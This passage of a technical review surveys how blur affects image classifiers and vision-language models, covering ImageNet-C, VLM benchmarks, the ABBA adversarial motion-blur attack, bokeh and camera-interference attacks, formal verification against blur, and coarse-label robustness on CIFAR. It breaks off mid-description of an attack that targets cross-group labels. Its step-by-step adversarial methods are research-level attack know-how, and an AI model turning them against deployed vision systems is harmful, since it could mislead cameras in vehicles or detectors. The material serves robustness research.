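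Blur makes fine labels less accurate. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested a simple classifier that identified bird species using image features from two vision-language models. Under the strongest of three Gaussian blurs, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 70.5% with features from Qwen2.5-VL, and from 69.4% to 40.0% with features from InternVL3. Accuracy fell less when the models themselves answered multiple-choice questions about the birds, from 74.0% to 64.3% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 61.2% to 55.5% for InternVL3. The simple classifier could only answer with a bird species, so its coarse label "bird" was always right, and its results don't show whether that label survives blur.

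### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, established a standard test of how well classifiers handle accidental image damage. They altered ImageNet photographs in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four of blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), four weather and lighting effects, and four digital changes such as JPEG compression. They applied each at five severities, producing 75 damaged versions of the test set. Gaussian blur was in a separate set, which developers could use to check their methods before the main test.

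Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the test was meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen in training. They also cite Vasiljevic and colleagues, who found that training a network on one type of blur was not enough for it to handle others.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The corruption error is

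100 × (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

A score of 100 means a network makes as many mistakes as AlexNet, and lower is better. ResNet-50 is a much stronger network than AlexNet, but blur removed much of its lead. It scored 75 for defocus blur, 78 for motion, 80 for zoom and 89 for glass. On clean photographs, its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, which would be a score of 55 on the same scale.

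A second score, the relative corruption error, counts only the mistakes that the corruption adds. Suppose AlexNet's error rate under defocus blur averages 80%. A score of 75 on the first measure then means that ResNet-50 averages 60%. Compared with clean images, AlexNet's error rate has risen by 36.5 points and ResNet-50's by 36.1, so blur adds about the same number of mistakes to each, even though ResNet-50 makes fewer in total. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 scored 76.7 on the first measure and 105.0 on the second. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

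Some later designs did better, such as the larger ResNeXt-101, which lowered the average corruption error to 62.2. Adding training pictures repainted in various artistic styles lowered ResNet-50's error from 76.7 to 69.3. These pictures make texture a less reliable clue, so the improvement fits the idea that reliance on texture is part of the problem.

ImageNet-C can't show whether coarse labels survive, because it counts only exact matches among ImageNet's 1,000 fine labels.

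### VLM-RobustBench

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied the same approach to vision-language models. They tested 11 open models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3) on pictures altered in 49 ways. Seven of the changes, such as turning the picture upside down, had a single setting, and the other 42 had three (low, middle and high severity), for a total of 133 settings. The main averages leave out two models that write out their reasoning before answering.

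The questions came from two existing multiple-choice sets. MMBench mostly tests what a model can make out in a picture, while MMMU-Pro contains professional-level questions with ten options each. The researchers used about a fifth of each set (869 and 532 questions) and told the nine models to reply with only the letter of their chosen option.

Low-severity glass blur lowered average accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 points, or about 70 of the 869 questions. Cutting the brightness to a tenth lowered it by only 1.6 points, although the darkened picture looks far worse to a person. The 1.6-point figure may be too low, since a breakdown in the same paper shows that the Qwen3-VL models lost an average of 4.0 points from that darkening. But those models still lost more from low-severity glass blur, at 7.0 points.

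Glass blur also did less harm as its severity rose. These are the average losses on MMBench, in percentage points, for the two families with three models each in the main comparison:

| Family and change | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, glass blur | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Qwen3-VL, zoom blur | 0.55 | 4.65 | 10.94 |
| Qwen3-VL, JPEG compression | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| InternVL3.5, glass blur | 9.81 | 8.28 | 7.11 |
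| InternVL3.5, zoom blur | 1.60 | 7.23 | 13.36 |
| InternVL3.5, JPEG compression | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in how these models process images. Most of the models cut an image into small square patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers. Glass blur rearranges the contents of the patches, while darkening leaves them in place. The researchers did not test this hypothesis directly.

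The paper doesn't explain why stronger glass blur does less damage. The only setting it lists for glass blur is the width of the smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 1.3. If the program swaps pixels equally far at every severity, the extra smoothing may hide the jagged edges that the swapping leaves behind. The "low" setting would then be the hardest for the models because those edges are most visible there. Ordinary blurs behave more as expected. As motion blur got stronger, the loss in the InternVL3.5 family rose from 0.7 points to 3.1 and then 7.3.

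Enlarging the picture by interpolation at the highest setting did more harm than blur, lowering MMBench scores by 26.3 to 33.9 points, depending on the model. Written-out reasoning did not help much. The two reasoning models lost an average of 1.8 and 3.0 points on MMBench over all 133 settings, close to the losses of the same-sized Qwen models that answered directly.

### How much the picture was worth

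A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without looking, by guessing or by using what it knows about the subject. Saxena and colleagues therefore also asked every question with the picture removed, and defined two measures:

visual gain = accuracy with the clean picture − accuracy with no picture

relative corruption error = accuracy lost to the change ÷ visual gain

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures and 42.0% with no pictures, a visual gain of 48.2 points. Low-severity glass blur lowered its score by 8.2 points, or 17% of that gain. A loss of 100% would mean that the blurred pictures helped no more than having none. On MMMU-Pro, the model got 35.2% right with clean pictures, and its visual gain was only 11.4 points. Glass blur lowered that score by 5.2 points, a smaller drop than on MMBench but 46% of the visual gain.

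The ratio becomes erratic when the visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of just 7.1 points and an average relative corruption error of −6.8%, meaning that the changes raised its score slightly on average. The model was barely using the pictures, so this result doesn't show that it is robust.

Blur also changes more answers than the drop in overall accuracy shows. Under low-severity glass blur, 10.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on MMBench went from right to wrong. Its accuracy fell by only 8.2 points, so about 2.4% must have gone from wrong to right.

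None of these measures can show a model's answer changing from "cat" to "animal", because the model has to pick one of the listed options. Suppose a model can tell only that blurred pictures of cats show animals. If the options are "cat", "truck", "chair" and "teapot", it will still choose "cat" and score 100%. If "dog" replaces "chair", it will have to guess between two animals and will score about 50% with the same blur. To detect the change to a coarser label, researchers have to let the model answer freely and compare its captions as the blur increases.

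### When a worse picture gets a better score

In some tests, blur raises the overall score. In June 2025, Xing, Guo and colleagues reported in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* that damaged pictures could help models with reasoning questions. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, scored 23.3 on the mathematics test MathVista with clean pictures and 24.4 with either motion or defocus blur. Defocus blur also slightly raised its score on the picture questions in ScienceQA, a school science test, from 64.85 to 65.20.

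Xing and colleagues found that damage made LLaVA-1.5 concentrate its attention on fewer parts of the picture, and they suggest that this helps it ignore irrelevant detail. The gains are small, though, and on MathVista the model got fewer than a quarter of the questions right. The much stronger Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 61.6 to 56.6 under motion blur and to 56.5 under defocus blur. Saxena and colleagues also saw a few gains, all under half a point, but caution that these may be noise.

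The paradox disappears when the answer depends on fine detail. Defocus blur lowered the scores of all three models in the study on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 77.9 to 54.2. Sharpening motion-blurred pictures with a restoration program raised that model's TextVQA score from 61.4 to 70.3 but lowered its MathVista score from 56.6 to 48.6. The same setup scored exactly zero on ScienceQA's picture questions, which looks more like a technical fault than an effect of the pictures.

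Results from November 2026 suggest that moderate blur does little harm to answers about everyday objects. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested their system on GQA, a set of questions about the objects in photographs and how they relate to one another. Under Gaussian blur, the system scored 59.31 at radius 1 and 59.76 at radius 2. It dropped to 55.28 only at radius 4, the strongest setting.

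That system was LLaVA-1.5 with its image encoder replaced by a newer one, DINOv3, so these are not ordinary LLaVA scores. The encoder turns pixels into features. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a test by Tu and colleagues of 84 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to phrases. In that test, the encoder's design strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

Zhu and colleagues also retrained the part that passes image features to the language model, using both clean and damaged pictures. Under the strongest blur, this raised the score only from 55.28 to 56.12. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct clean image features from damaged ones. They report higher accuracy and smaller losses under corruptions like those in ImageNet-C.

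GQA lets a model answer in its own words, so it could answer "animal" when it can no longer make out a cat. But Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly, apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation, so "animal" would score zero.

### Commercial models

Tests of commercial models on damaged pictures have used charts and chemistry problems more than photographs of objects. In *Losing the Plot* (2025), which tested models on questions about charts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on clean charts, at 88%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped to 45% under severe motion blur and 51% under severe defocus blur. GPT-4o was moderately robust but often gave confident answers even as its accuracy fell. The models kept answering even when people could barely read the charts.

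Blur makes charts especially hard to read because the answer may depend on a thin line or a small number. A cat's outline is much larger, so these losses probably overstate how much the same blur would reduce accuracy on the label "cat", and overstate it even more for "animal".

*BRUCE* (2026) tests newer models on chemistry questions with damaged pictures, though the damage is not specifically blur. Two open models, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, were consistently among the most robust. GPT-4.1 was capable but fragile, while Gemini 3.5 Flash struggled with both the chemistry and the damage. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on one multiple-choice set even with clean pictures. Random guessing would score higher, so the cause is more likely the format or scoring of its answers, and its results on that set are weak evidence about its vision.

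## Motion blur designed to mislead: the ABBA attack

An attacker can tailor blur to one photograph and one classifier, unlike accidental blur, which doesn't depend on the classifier. The attacker uses the gradient to find the blur that raises the loss most. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, introduced one such attack, the motion-based adversarial blur attack (ABBA). They built two main versions. The first blurs every pixel differently and fools classifiers more often, but the resulting pictures look noisy. The second imitates the blur from a moving object or camera.

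### A separate kernel for every pixel

Most blurs apply one kernel to the whole picture. In the first version of ABBA, each pixel has its own kernel and the optimiser tunes all of them. The new value of pixel p is

x′ₚ = sum of kₚq · xq over the pixels q near p

where xq is the original value of pixel q and kₚq is the weight that p's kernel gives it. The weights in each kernel add up to one, and the largest weight has to be the one on the pixel itself. The budget limits how many weights in a kernel may be above zero. If the limit is 1, the picture can't change. If it is 15, each pixel can mix with 14 others.

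Averaging usually smooths a picture, but this version can produce something like noise because it can average neighbouring pixels in different directions. Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a cat's fur have the values 92, 100 and 108. Mixing 60% of the middle value with 40% of the left one gives 96.8, while mixing it with 40% of the right one gives 103.2. The optimiser uses whichever raises the loss, and can do the opposite at the next pixel. This gives the attack nearly as much freedom as the one on the panda, which moved each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount.

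How much blur can change a pixel depends on the pixels around it. A patch of plain sky can't change at all, because averaging identical values gives the same value, but a pixel beside a sharp edge can change a lot. If all the pixels had to share one blur kernel, the optimiser could only smear the whole picture in the same way.

### Making the blur look like motion

The second version gives up most of this freedom. It works as follows:

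1. A program called PoolNet finds the most prominent object and separates it from the background.
2. The attack starts with no shift for either region and with weights that leave the picture unchanged.
3. It divides each region's shift into N equal parts and makes N copies of the picture, moving the object and the background one part further in each copy.
4. It averages the copies using the current weights.
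5. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the shifts and the weights.
6. It adjusts both to raise the loss and returns to step 3, stopping when the classifier gives a wrong label or when the rounds run out (after ten in the main tests).

The object's pixels share one set of weights, and the background's pixels share another. With 15 copies, the optimiser adjusts 30 weights and four shift values (one horizontal and one vertical for each region), or 34 numbers in total. The pixel-by-pixel version would have 150,000 weights for a 10,000-pixel picture.

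If an object moves at a steady speed while the shutter is open, each of its positions contributes equally to the photograph. ABBA can weight the positions unequally, as if the object had spent longer at some of them. The result can look like ordinary motion blur even though steady movement wouldn't produce it.

### How often it worked

Guo and colleagues used ImageNet-style pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They computed the blur with the gradients of one network, Inception v3, and tested other networks on the same blurred pictures. In the main tests, each kernel had up to 15 weights, and each region could shift by up to 40% of the picture's size in each direction.

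The table gives the percentage of altered pictures that fooled each network. The network in the last column was built to resist adversarial noise. MI-FGSM repeats the gradient-sign step with momentum, and TIDIM is a noise attack designed to transfer between networks.

| Change to the picture | Inception v3 (attacked) | Inception v4 | Xception | Defended Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
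| Gaussian blur | 34.7 | 22.7 | 26.1 | 19.3 |
| Defocus blur | 30.0 | 16.8 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| ABBA, object only | 21.0 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| ABBA, object and background | 65.6 | 31.2 | 33.5 | 41.2 |
| ABBA, pixel by pixel | 89.2 | 65.5 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| MI-FGSM noise | 97.8 | 47.1 | 47.7 | 9.5 |
| TIDIM noise | 98.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 | 37.4 |

The natural-looking blur was less effective than noise on the network it was computed for. It was much more effective than MI-FGSM on the defended network, but so was plain Gaussian blur, which isn't designed to fool any network. The defence was built for noise, so this comparison mostly shows that the defence is weak against blur.

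A control in the supplement helps separate the effect of aiming the blur at a network from the effect of losing detail. Guo and colleagues let the optimiser choose the shifts but gave every copy equal weight, as in ordinary motion blur. This fooled Inception v3, the attacked network, 36.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for ABBA in the same test. On Inception v4, the equal-weight blur succeeded 20.8% of the time, about two-thirds of ABBA's 31.1%. Tuning the weights added about 29 points on Inception v3 but only 10 on Inception v4.

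ABBA's success rate on Inception v3 rose to 94.8% with kernels of up to about 50 weights and shifts of up to the full size of the picture, but the blur became much easier to see. Guo and colleagues chose the smaller settings as a compromise between success and appearance.

Their success rate counts any wrong label, so it doesn't show whether a blurred cat became a dog or a truck. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) has examples of both kinds of error. Under a Gaussian blur attack, a classifier labelled a car "truck", which is still a vehicle, and a plane "bird", which is not. A reviewer of the ABBA paper asked for an attack that could produce a chosen label, and was satisfied when the authors' reply partly showed that this was possible.

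### Can software remove the blur?

Guo and colleagues also passed the blurred pictures through DeblurGANv2, a program that sharpens motion-blurred photographs, before giving them to Inception v3. At first they used the program as its developers had trained it, on ordinary motion blur. Later they retrained it on pictures made with ABBA. These are the success rates before and after sharpening:

| Blur | No sharpening | Original DeblurGANv2 | Retrained DeblurGANv2 |
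|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 65.3% | 31.4% | 22.9% |
| Equal weights | 36.4% | 15.2% | 26.4% |

The original deblurring program removed 52% of ABBA's successes and 58% of equal-weight blur's. The gap was wider on Inception v4, at 22% and 52%. The paper presents this as evidence that ABBA resists deblurring. But a reviewer objected that the program had not been trained on ABBA's kind of blur, and the retraining experiment supports that objection. The retrained program removed 65% of ABBA's successes but only 27% of equal-weight blur's. The program seems to work best on whichever blur it was trained on, so ABBA probably resisted it more because its blur was missing from the training data than because that blur is harder to undo.

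Training the classifier on blurred pictures helps too. When Guo and colleagues added 200,000 ABBA pictures to about 1.1 million clean ones, the error rate of Inception-ResNet v2 on ImageNet-C's motion blur fell from 73.0% to 53.2%. They compared this only with training on clean pictures, so training on pictures with ordinary motion blur might have helped as much.

### Moving a real camera

The computed blur had to be simplified before a camera movement could reproduce it. The copies had to have equal weights because a person can't control how much each moment of an exposure contributes to a photograph. The object and the background had to share one shift so that moving the camera alone would be enough. Converting this shift into a camera movement also required knowing the distance to the object and the properties of the lens.

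Guo and colleagues first tried this in AirSim, a simulator that provides the distance to everything in view. They used a neighbourhood scene with 70 cars and chose views that the classifier labelled correctly. For each car, they computed a blur, moved the simulated camera along the corresponding straight line and averaged the pictures it took on the way.

The computed blur fooled Inception v3 in 97.6% of trials, and the blur from the moving camera fooled it in 85.3%. These percentages fit 82 trials, not 70. On three other networks, the computed blur succeeded 82.9% to 90.2% of the time, but the camera's blur succeeded only 9.7% to 14.6% of the time.

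That drop limits the threat, because an attacker who didn't know which network was behind the camera would usually fail. It also suggests that aiming the blur at a particular network mattered, since all four networks should have failed if the camera had just blurred the cars beyond recognition.

The phone test was much smaller. The researchers photographed a cup, computed a blur that fooled Inception v3, and then took a longer exposure while moving the phone in the computed direction. They ignored the cup's distance and found a suitable length of movement by trial and error. Inception v3 mislabelled the resulting photograph too. The supplement shows four more examples, but a success rate can't be calculated from a handful of successes, and a hand-held phone doesn't follow a computed path exactly.

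Blur can also come from interference with the camera itself. Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found in *Poltergeist* that sound directed at a camera's image stabiliser could blur its pictures enough to mislead four academic object detectors and one commercial system. The detectors missed objects, reported objects that weren't there, or gave objects the wrong label. Researchers still model tests on that work. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational motion blur to driving systems that combine camera and radar.

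An attack on video can use real movement. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking*, pointed out that ABBA simulates motion from a single photograph. Their attack instead measures how each part of the scene moved between two neighbouring frames, then tunes how that movement is spread over the exposure and how much each moment contributes to the blur. It significantly lowered the accuracy of four programs that follow an object through a video. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) extends gradient-tuned motion blur to programs that follow several objects at once, blurring each frame by averaging ten shifted copies of it.

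### Gaussian blur and artificial bokeh

Gaussian blur has very few parameters to optimise. In *Blurring Fools the Network*, Zhao and Li (2020) optimised only the width of the blur in each colour channel. They tested 250 ImageNet pictures from five classes, including tractors, turtles and mushrooms. With a kernel 9 pixels across, ResNet-50 mislabelled 95.2% of the pictures and DenseNet-121 mislabelled 96.1%. With a kernel 3 pixels across, they mislabelled 47.6% and 44.1%.

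The optimiser seems to have contributed almost nothing to these results. The starting width was so large that the corner weight of the 9-pixel kernel was about 85% of the centre weight, making the blur close to a plain average over a square. This initial blur changed the label for about 97% to 98% of the pictures before any tuning. The wrong labels also had fairly low confidence, as one would expect if the blur mainly removed evidence for the right label and added little for any other.

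The error rates are surprisingly high. In the ABBA tests, a nominally wider Gaussian blur caused Inception v3 to mislabel images only 34.7% of the time. The choice of classes, networks or image preparation may explain the difference, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to how much Gaussian blur usually reduces accuracy.

Bokeh is the soft background in a portrait taken with a wide lens opening. Phones often imitate it with software that estimates a map of distances in the scene and blurs the distant parts. In *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers by altering this map, not the original photograph.

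Ordinary artificial bokeh lowered the accuracy of four networks by an average of 7 percentage points. The attack brought all four below 10%. ResNet-50 got 92.3% of the sharp pictures right, 86.4% with ordinary bokeh and 4.6% with attacked bokeh. The attack worked poorly on networks it wasn't made to fool. Pictures made to fool ResNet-50 lowered DenseNet's accuracy to only 77.1%, from 88.5% with ordinary bokeh.

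The simplest version of the attack changed no value in the distance map by more than 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a small change in distance would hardly affect the blur from a real lens. The attack probably works by exploiting the neural network that renders the bokeh, which can turn tiny changes in its input into larger changes in the picture. If so, the result applies more to photo software than to photographs taken with a real wide-aperture lens.

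### What counts as a small blur?

In the published reviews of the ABBA paper, *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020), reviewers disagreed about whether a visible blur counts as an adversarial attack. One argued that a program could easily detect and reject heavily blurred pictures, and that ordinary deblurring could repair slightly blurred ones. This reviewer considered noise a better test of a classifier because it is hard to see and to remove. Another reviewer replied that an attack is worth studying if its pictures look natural enough to deceive people who aren't prepared for it.

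Guo and colleagues similarly argue that adversarial noise hardly ever occurs outside a laboratory, whereas cameras produce motion blur every day, so people have little reason to suspect an attack when a picture is blurred. A car or robot that rejected blurred pictures would lose many harmless frames along with the attacked ones, because its camera is often moving.

A change too small to see leaves the true label intact, but a natural-looking blur can make the object unrecognisable. The classifier's answer then isn't clearly a mistake, since a person might not recognise the object either. How much blur is too much also depends on the label, since a person can sometimes recognise an animal in an image too blurred to show that it is a cat.

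Guo and colleagues used BRISQUE to assess the images' appearance. This program scores how far a picture departs from the statistics of natural photographs. ABBA's scores stayed good as its success rate on the attacked network rose, while noise attacks' scores got worse. On other networks, the best noise attacks had better scores than ABBA at higher success rates. BRISQUE does not measure whether people can still name the object, which would require testing people.

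A per-pixel budget is no better. If one-pixel stripes alternate between pixel values of 0 and 200, moving the pattern sideways by one pixel changes every value by 200, yet the pattern looks the same.

An earlier method allowed each pixel to take any value between the lowest and highest in its neighbourhood. This covers every possible averaging kernel, but also many changes that aren't blur. In the striped picture, every pixel could take any value from 0 to 200 independently of the others, so the method would allow almost any image. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) tried this method on four sets of networks and could not certify a single picture, even with a kernel only 3 pixels across.

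Their own method describes a blur by the size of its kernel and a strength z between 0 and 1:

kernel = (1 − z) × no blur + z × full blur

For a horizontal motion blur 3 pixels long with strength z, the centre pixel has weight 1 − 2z/3 and each neighbour has weight z/3. A dark pixel of value 0 between a bright pixel of value 200 and another pixel of value 0 rises to about 27 at z = 0.4 and about 67 at full strength, z = 1. Because the pixels all change together with z, a verifier has to check only one adjustable number.

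The table shows how many of 50 CIFAR-10 pictures were certified for a ResNet-18 network under diagonal motion blur. A picture is certified if there is a proof that no blur strength up to the limit changes its label.

| Kernel size (pixels) | Strength up to 0.2 | Strength up to 0.6 | Strength up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 44 | 40 |
| 5 | 46 | 38 | 26 |
| 7 | 46 | 36 | 21 |
| 9 | 46 | 35 | 17 |

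For every picture that they could not certify here, the verifier found a blur that changed the label.

The larger kernels are severe for pictures this small, since nine pixels is more than a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture. The direction of the blur also matters. On handwritten digits with a full-strength 9-pixel motion blur, Brückner and Lomuscio could certify 36 of 45 pictures at 90° but only 13 at 135°. ABBA limits horizontal and vertical shifts separately, so a diagonal shift can be about 1.4 times as long as a horizontal one. Guo and colleagues think this is the main reason their attack worked best at about 45°.

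These certificates cover only blurs at a few chosen angles. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), Duong, Nguyen and colleagues instead set limits on the individual weights of the kernel, so that one check could cover, for example, all angles between 0° and 45°. They also allowed noise of up to 0.04 per pixel value on top of the blur. On five sets of networks, noise alone produced a wrong label in 0% to 20% of cases, and blur from a few fixed kernels did so in up to 53%. Noise combined with freely varying kernels did so in 65% to 99%.

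Some of the increase comes from allowing changes that aren't blur. In the example for angles from 0° to 45°, 11 weights can each vary between 0 and 1/5, and they don't have to add up to one. Their sum can be anything from 0 to 2.2, so the picture can become much darker or brighter. Duong and colleagues ruled out the most extreme results by counting only pictures that were similar enough to the originals, as measured by a neural network.

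For a system with a known camera, the limits can come from the hardware. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes such a check for a wildfire detector. The manufacturer supplied a formula for the blur that takes four numbers, two for the target's position, one for its brightness and one for the spread of the blur. Because verifiers can't easily handle this formula, the researchers trained a small network to imitate it and placed it in front of the detector. They could then set a range for each number and check the detector against the blurs within those ranges.

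## CIFAR images: when the wrong label stays in the right group

When an attack made a classifier give a wrong label, Ma and colleagues checked whether it was still in the right group. They used CIFAR-10, whose ten labels divide into six animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship and truck). They also used CIFAR-100, a similar collection of tiny photographs with 100 labels in 20 groups of five. The group "people", for example, contains "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman".

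Ordinary classifiers were attacked with 20 steps of untargeted PGD at a budget of 8/255. Of the resulting wrong fine labels, 80.0% were in the right group on CIFAR-10 and 36.8% on CIFAR-100.

### What chance would give

Ma and colleagues compare these figures with 50% and 5%, the chance of hitting the right group when picking one of two groups, or one of 20, at random. But a wrong fine label can't be the correct one, which leaves one label fewer in the right group. If the classifier picked at random among the wrong labels, a CIFAR-10 animal would get another animal five times in nine, and a vehicle would get another vehicle three times in nine. Six-tenths of the test pictures show animals, so the chance rate is

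0.6 × 5/9 + 0.4 × 3/9 = 0.467

or about 47%. On CIFAR-100, four of the 99 wrong labels are in the right group, which gives 4.0%.

The CIFAR-10 figure is therefore 1.7 times the chance rate, and the CIFAR-100 figure is nine times. CIFAR-100 gives stronger evidence that wrong labels tend to be similar to the right ones, even though most of its wrong labels fall outside the right group.

The 36.8% may be too high, though. Another table in the same paper gives the ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier a fine accuracy of 0.01% and a coarse accuracy of 24.89% under what should be the same attack. Nearly every fine label was wrong, so only about 25% of the errors can have stayed in the right group, which is still six times the chance rate. The paper doesn't explain the difference between 36.8% and 25%.

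Errors on clean pictures stayed in the right group 84.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 33.7% on CIFAR-100, about as often as errors under attack. But the attack caused far more errors, so it damaged the coarse label more often. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier put 20.3% of attacked pictures in the wrong group, about 19 times the 1.1% for clean ones. The similar rates therefore don't support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that an untargeted attack is "just as ineffective" as no attack at damaging the coarse label.

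The groups are also a little arbitrary. CIFAR-100 has two groups of vehicles, one with "bus" and the other with "streetcar", so calling a bus a streetcar is a cross-group error. So is calling a dolphin a shark. With only two levels of labels, both errors count the same as calling a dolphin a bus. A deeper label tree can distinguish degrees of error.

### Why similar labels win

An untargeted attack only lowers the probability of the true label; the attacker doesn't choose which label replaces it. The new label tends to be one that was already nearly as probable, which for a cat is usually another animal, such as a dog. Hou, Han and Li describe similar labels as "virtual targets" of each other in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*.

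The same pattern appears in ImageNet's much larger photographs. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly. They used one network to compute changes to the photographs and kept the roughly 289,000 altered pictures that another network also mislabelled. About 71% of the wrong labels were among that other network's top five labels for the unaltered photograph.

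The paper gives the number of labels in each group, so the chance rates follow in the same way as for CIFAR:

| Original photograph | Wrong labels that stayed in the group | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any organism | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| Dog family | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Cat family | 51.3% | 1.2% |

Wrong labels seem most likely to stay within the dog family, but that family has 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Relative to chance, the tendency to stay within the family is much stronger for cats, which have only 13 labels. The study's PGD budget was 38/255, large enough for the changes to be visible, so the pattern isn't limited to tiny changes. But Ozbulak and colleagues counted only changes that also fooled a second network, and these may lead to similar labels more often than changes that fool a single network.

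Classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks also confuse similar classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) trained such models on six image datasets and counted how often they mistook each class for each other class. The models often confused cats with dogs but almost never labeled dogs as trucks. Under the PGD attack, one CIFAR-10 model was 71.6% accurate on automobiles but only 25.3% accurate on cats, and it averaged 66% over the four vehicle classes and 43% over the six animal classes. The animals may do worse partly because each resembles more of the other classes in CIFAR-10.

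### What merging labels guarantees

The attacker has fewer ways to succeed if "dog" is an acceptable answer for a cat. This can be stated precisely when the system derives the coarse label from the highest-scoring fine label, so that "cat" and "dog" both become "animal" and "truck" becomes "vehicle".

Each fine label belongs to exactly one group, so any change that flips the coarse label, for instance from "animal" to "vehicle", must also flip the fine label. The smallest change that flips the coarse label is therefore at least as large as the smallest change that flips the fine label.

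The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how the attacker measures the size of a change, so it holds for noise, blur and any other kind of change. A certificate for the fine label also covers the coarse one, and under any attack budget, the true robust accuracy for coarse labels is at least as high as for fine labels.

Merging "cat" and "dog" into one "animal" label can help a lot or not at all. Suppose a classifier scores each label with a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and the weights for "cat" differ from those for "dog" and for "truck" by 0.01 at every value. Suppose also that "cat" leads "dog" by 0.5 and "truck" by 2.0. Changing every pixel value by one level out of 255, in whichever direction favors the trailing label, narrows its gap by 10,000 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.39. "Dog" can then overtake "cat" after about 1.3 levels, while "truck" needs at least 5.1.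 But if "truck" had been the runner-up, 0.5 behind, it could have won after the same 1.3 levels, and merging the animals would not have helped.

### Where the guarantee fails

The proof no longer works if the system adds up the probabilities within each group and picks the group with the larger total. These invented numbers show a small change to a picture of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Car | Animal total | Vehicle total |
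|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| After | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

"Cat" is the most probable fine label in both rows, but the coarse label changes from "animal" to "vehicle". The attacker only had to move probability between two less probable labels, from "dog" to "car".

Adding up the probabilities in each group can also keep the coarse label correct. In the earlier example of a blurred cat, "chicken" was the most probable fine label, but "mammal" still had a larger total than "bird". So adding may do better or worse than looking up the group of the most probable fine label.

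A separate model trained only on coarse labels has its own decision boundary, which may lie closer to the picture than any boundary of the fine model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect this in *Feature Averaging*, where they show that, under certain conditions, a simple network trained on two coarse labels learns to blend the features of all the fine classes within each label.

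A simplified version has ten features, one for each fine class, with five classes in each coarse group. A typical picture of the first class has a value of 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other nine. The blended model adds the five features of the first group and subtracts the five of the second, so this picture scores 1 and the model gives the right answer. Now the attacker lowers each feature in the first group by 0.1 and raises each one in the second by 0.1. The score becomes

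(0.9 − 0.4) − 0.5 = 0

which puts the picture on the boundary. The total size of the change is √(10 × 0.1²), or about 0.32.

This change would barely affect a model that uses only the largest feature, because the first feature is still 0.9 and no other is above 0.1. To fool this model, the attacker has to lower the first feature to 0.5 and raise one from the other group to 0.5, a change of size √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. With more fine classes per group, the blended model is even easier to fool, because the attacker can spread the change over more features.

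Li and colleagues trained one network on all ten CIFAR-10 labels and another on two groups of those labels, then attacked both with PGD and scored them on the two-group task. The ten-label network was more accurate at every attack size. They formed the groups by splitting the list of labels in half, which put "airplane" with "cat" and "dog" with "truck". Blending features may do less harm when the members of a group look alike. They also prove that training on fine labels doesn't guarantee robustness, since a ten-label network can classify every clean picture correctly and still blend its features.

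### An attack that leaves the group

Ma and colleagues built an attack to find cross-group errors. For a picture of a cat it works like this:

1. List every fine label outside the true group. For a CIFAR-10 cat, these are the four vehicles.
2. Pick one as the target.
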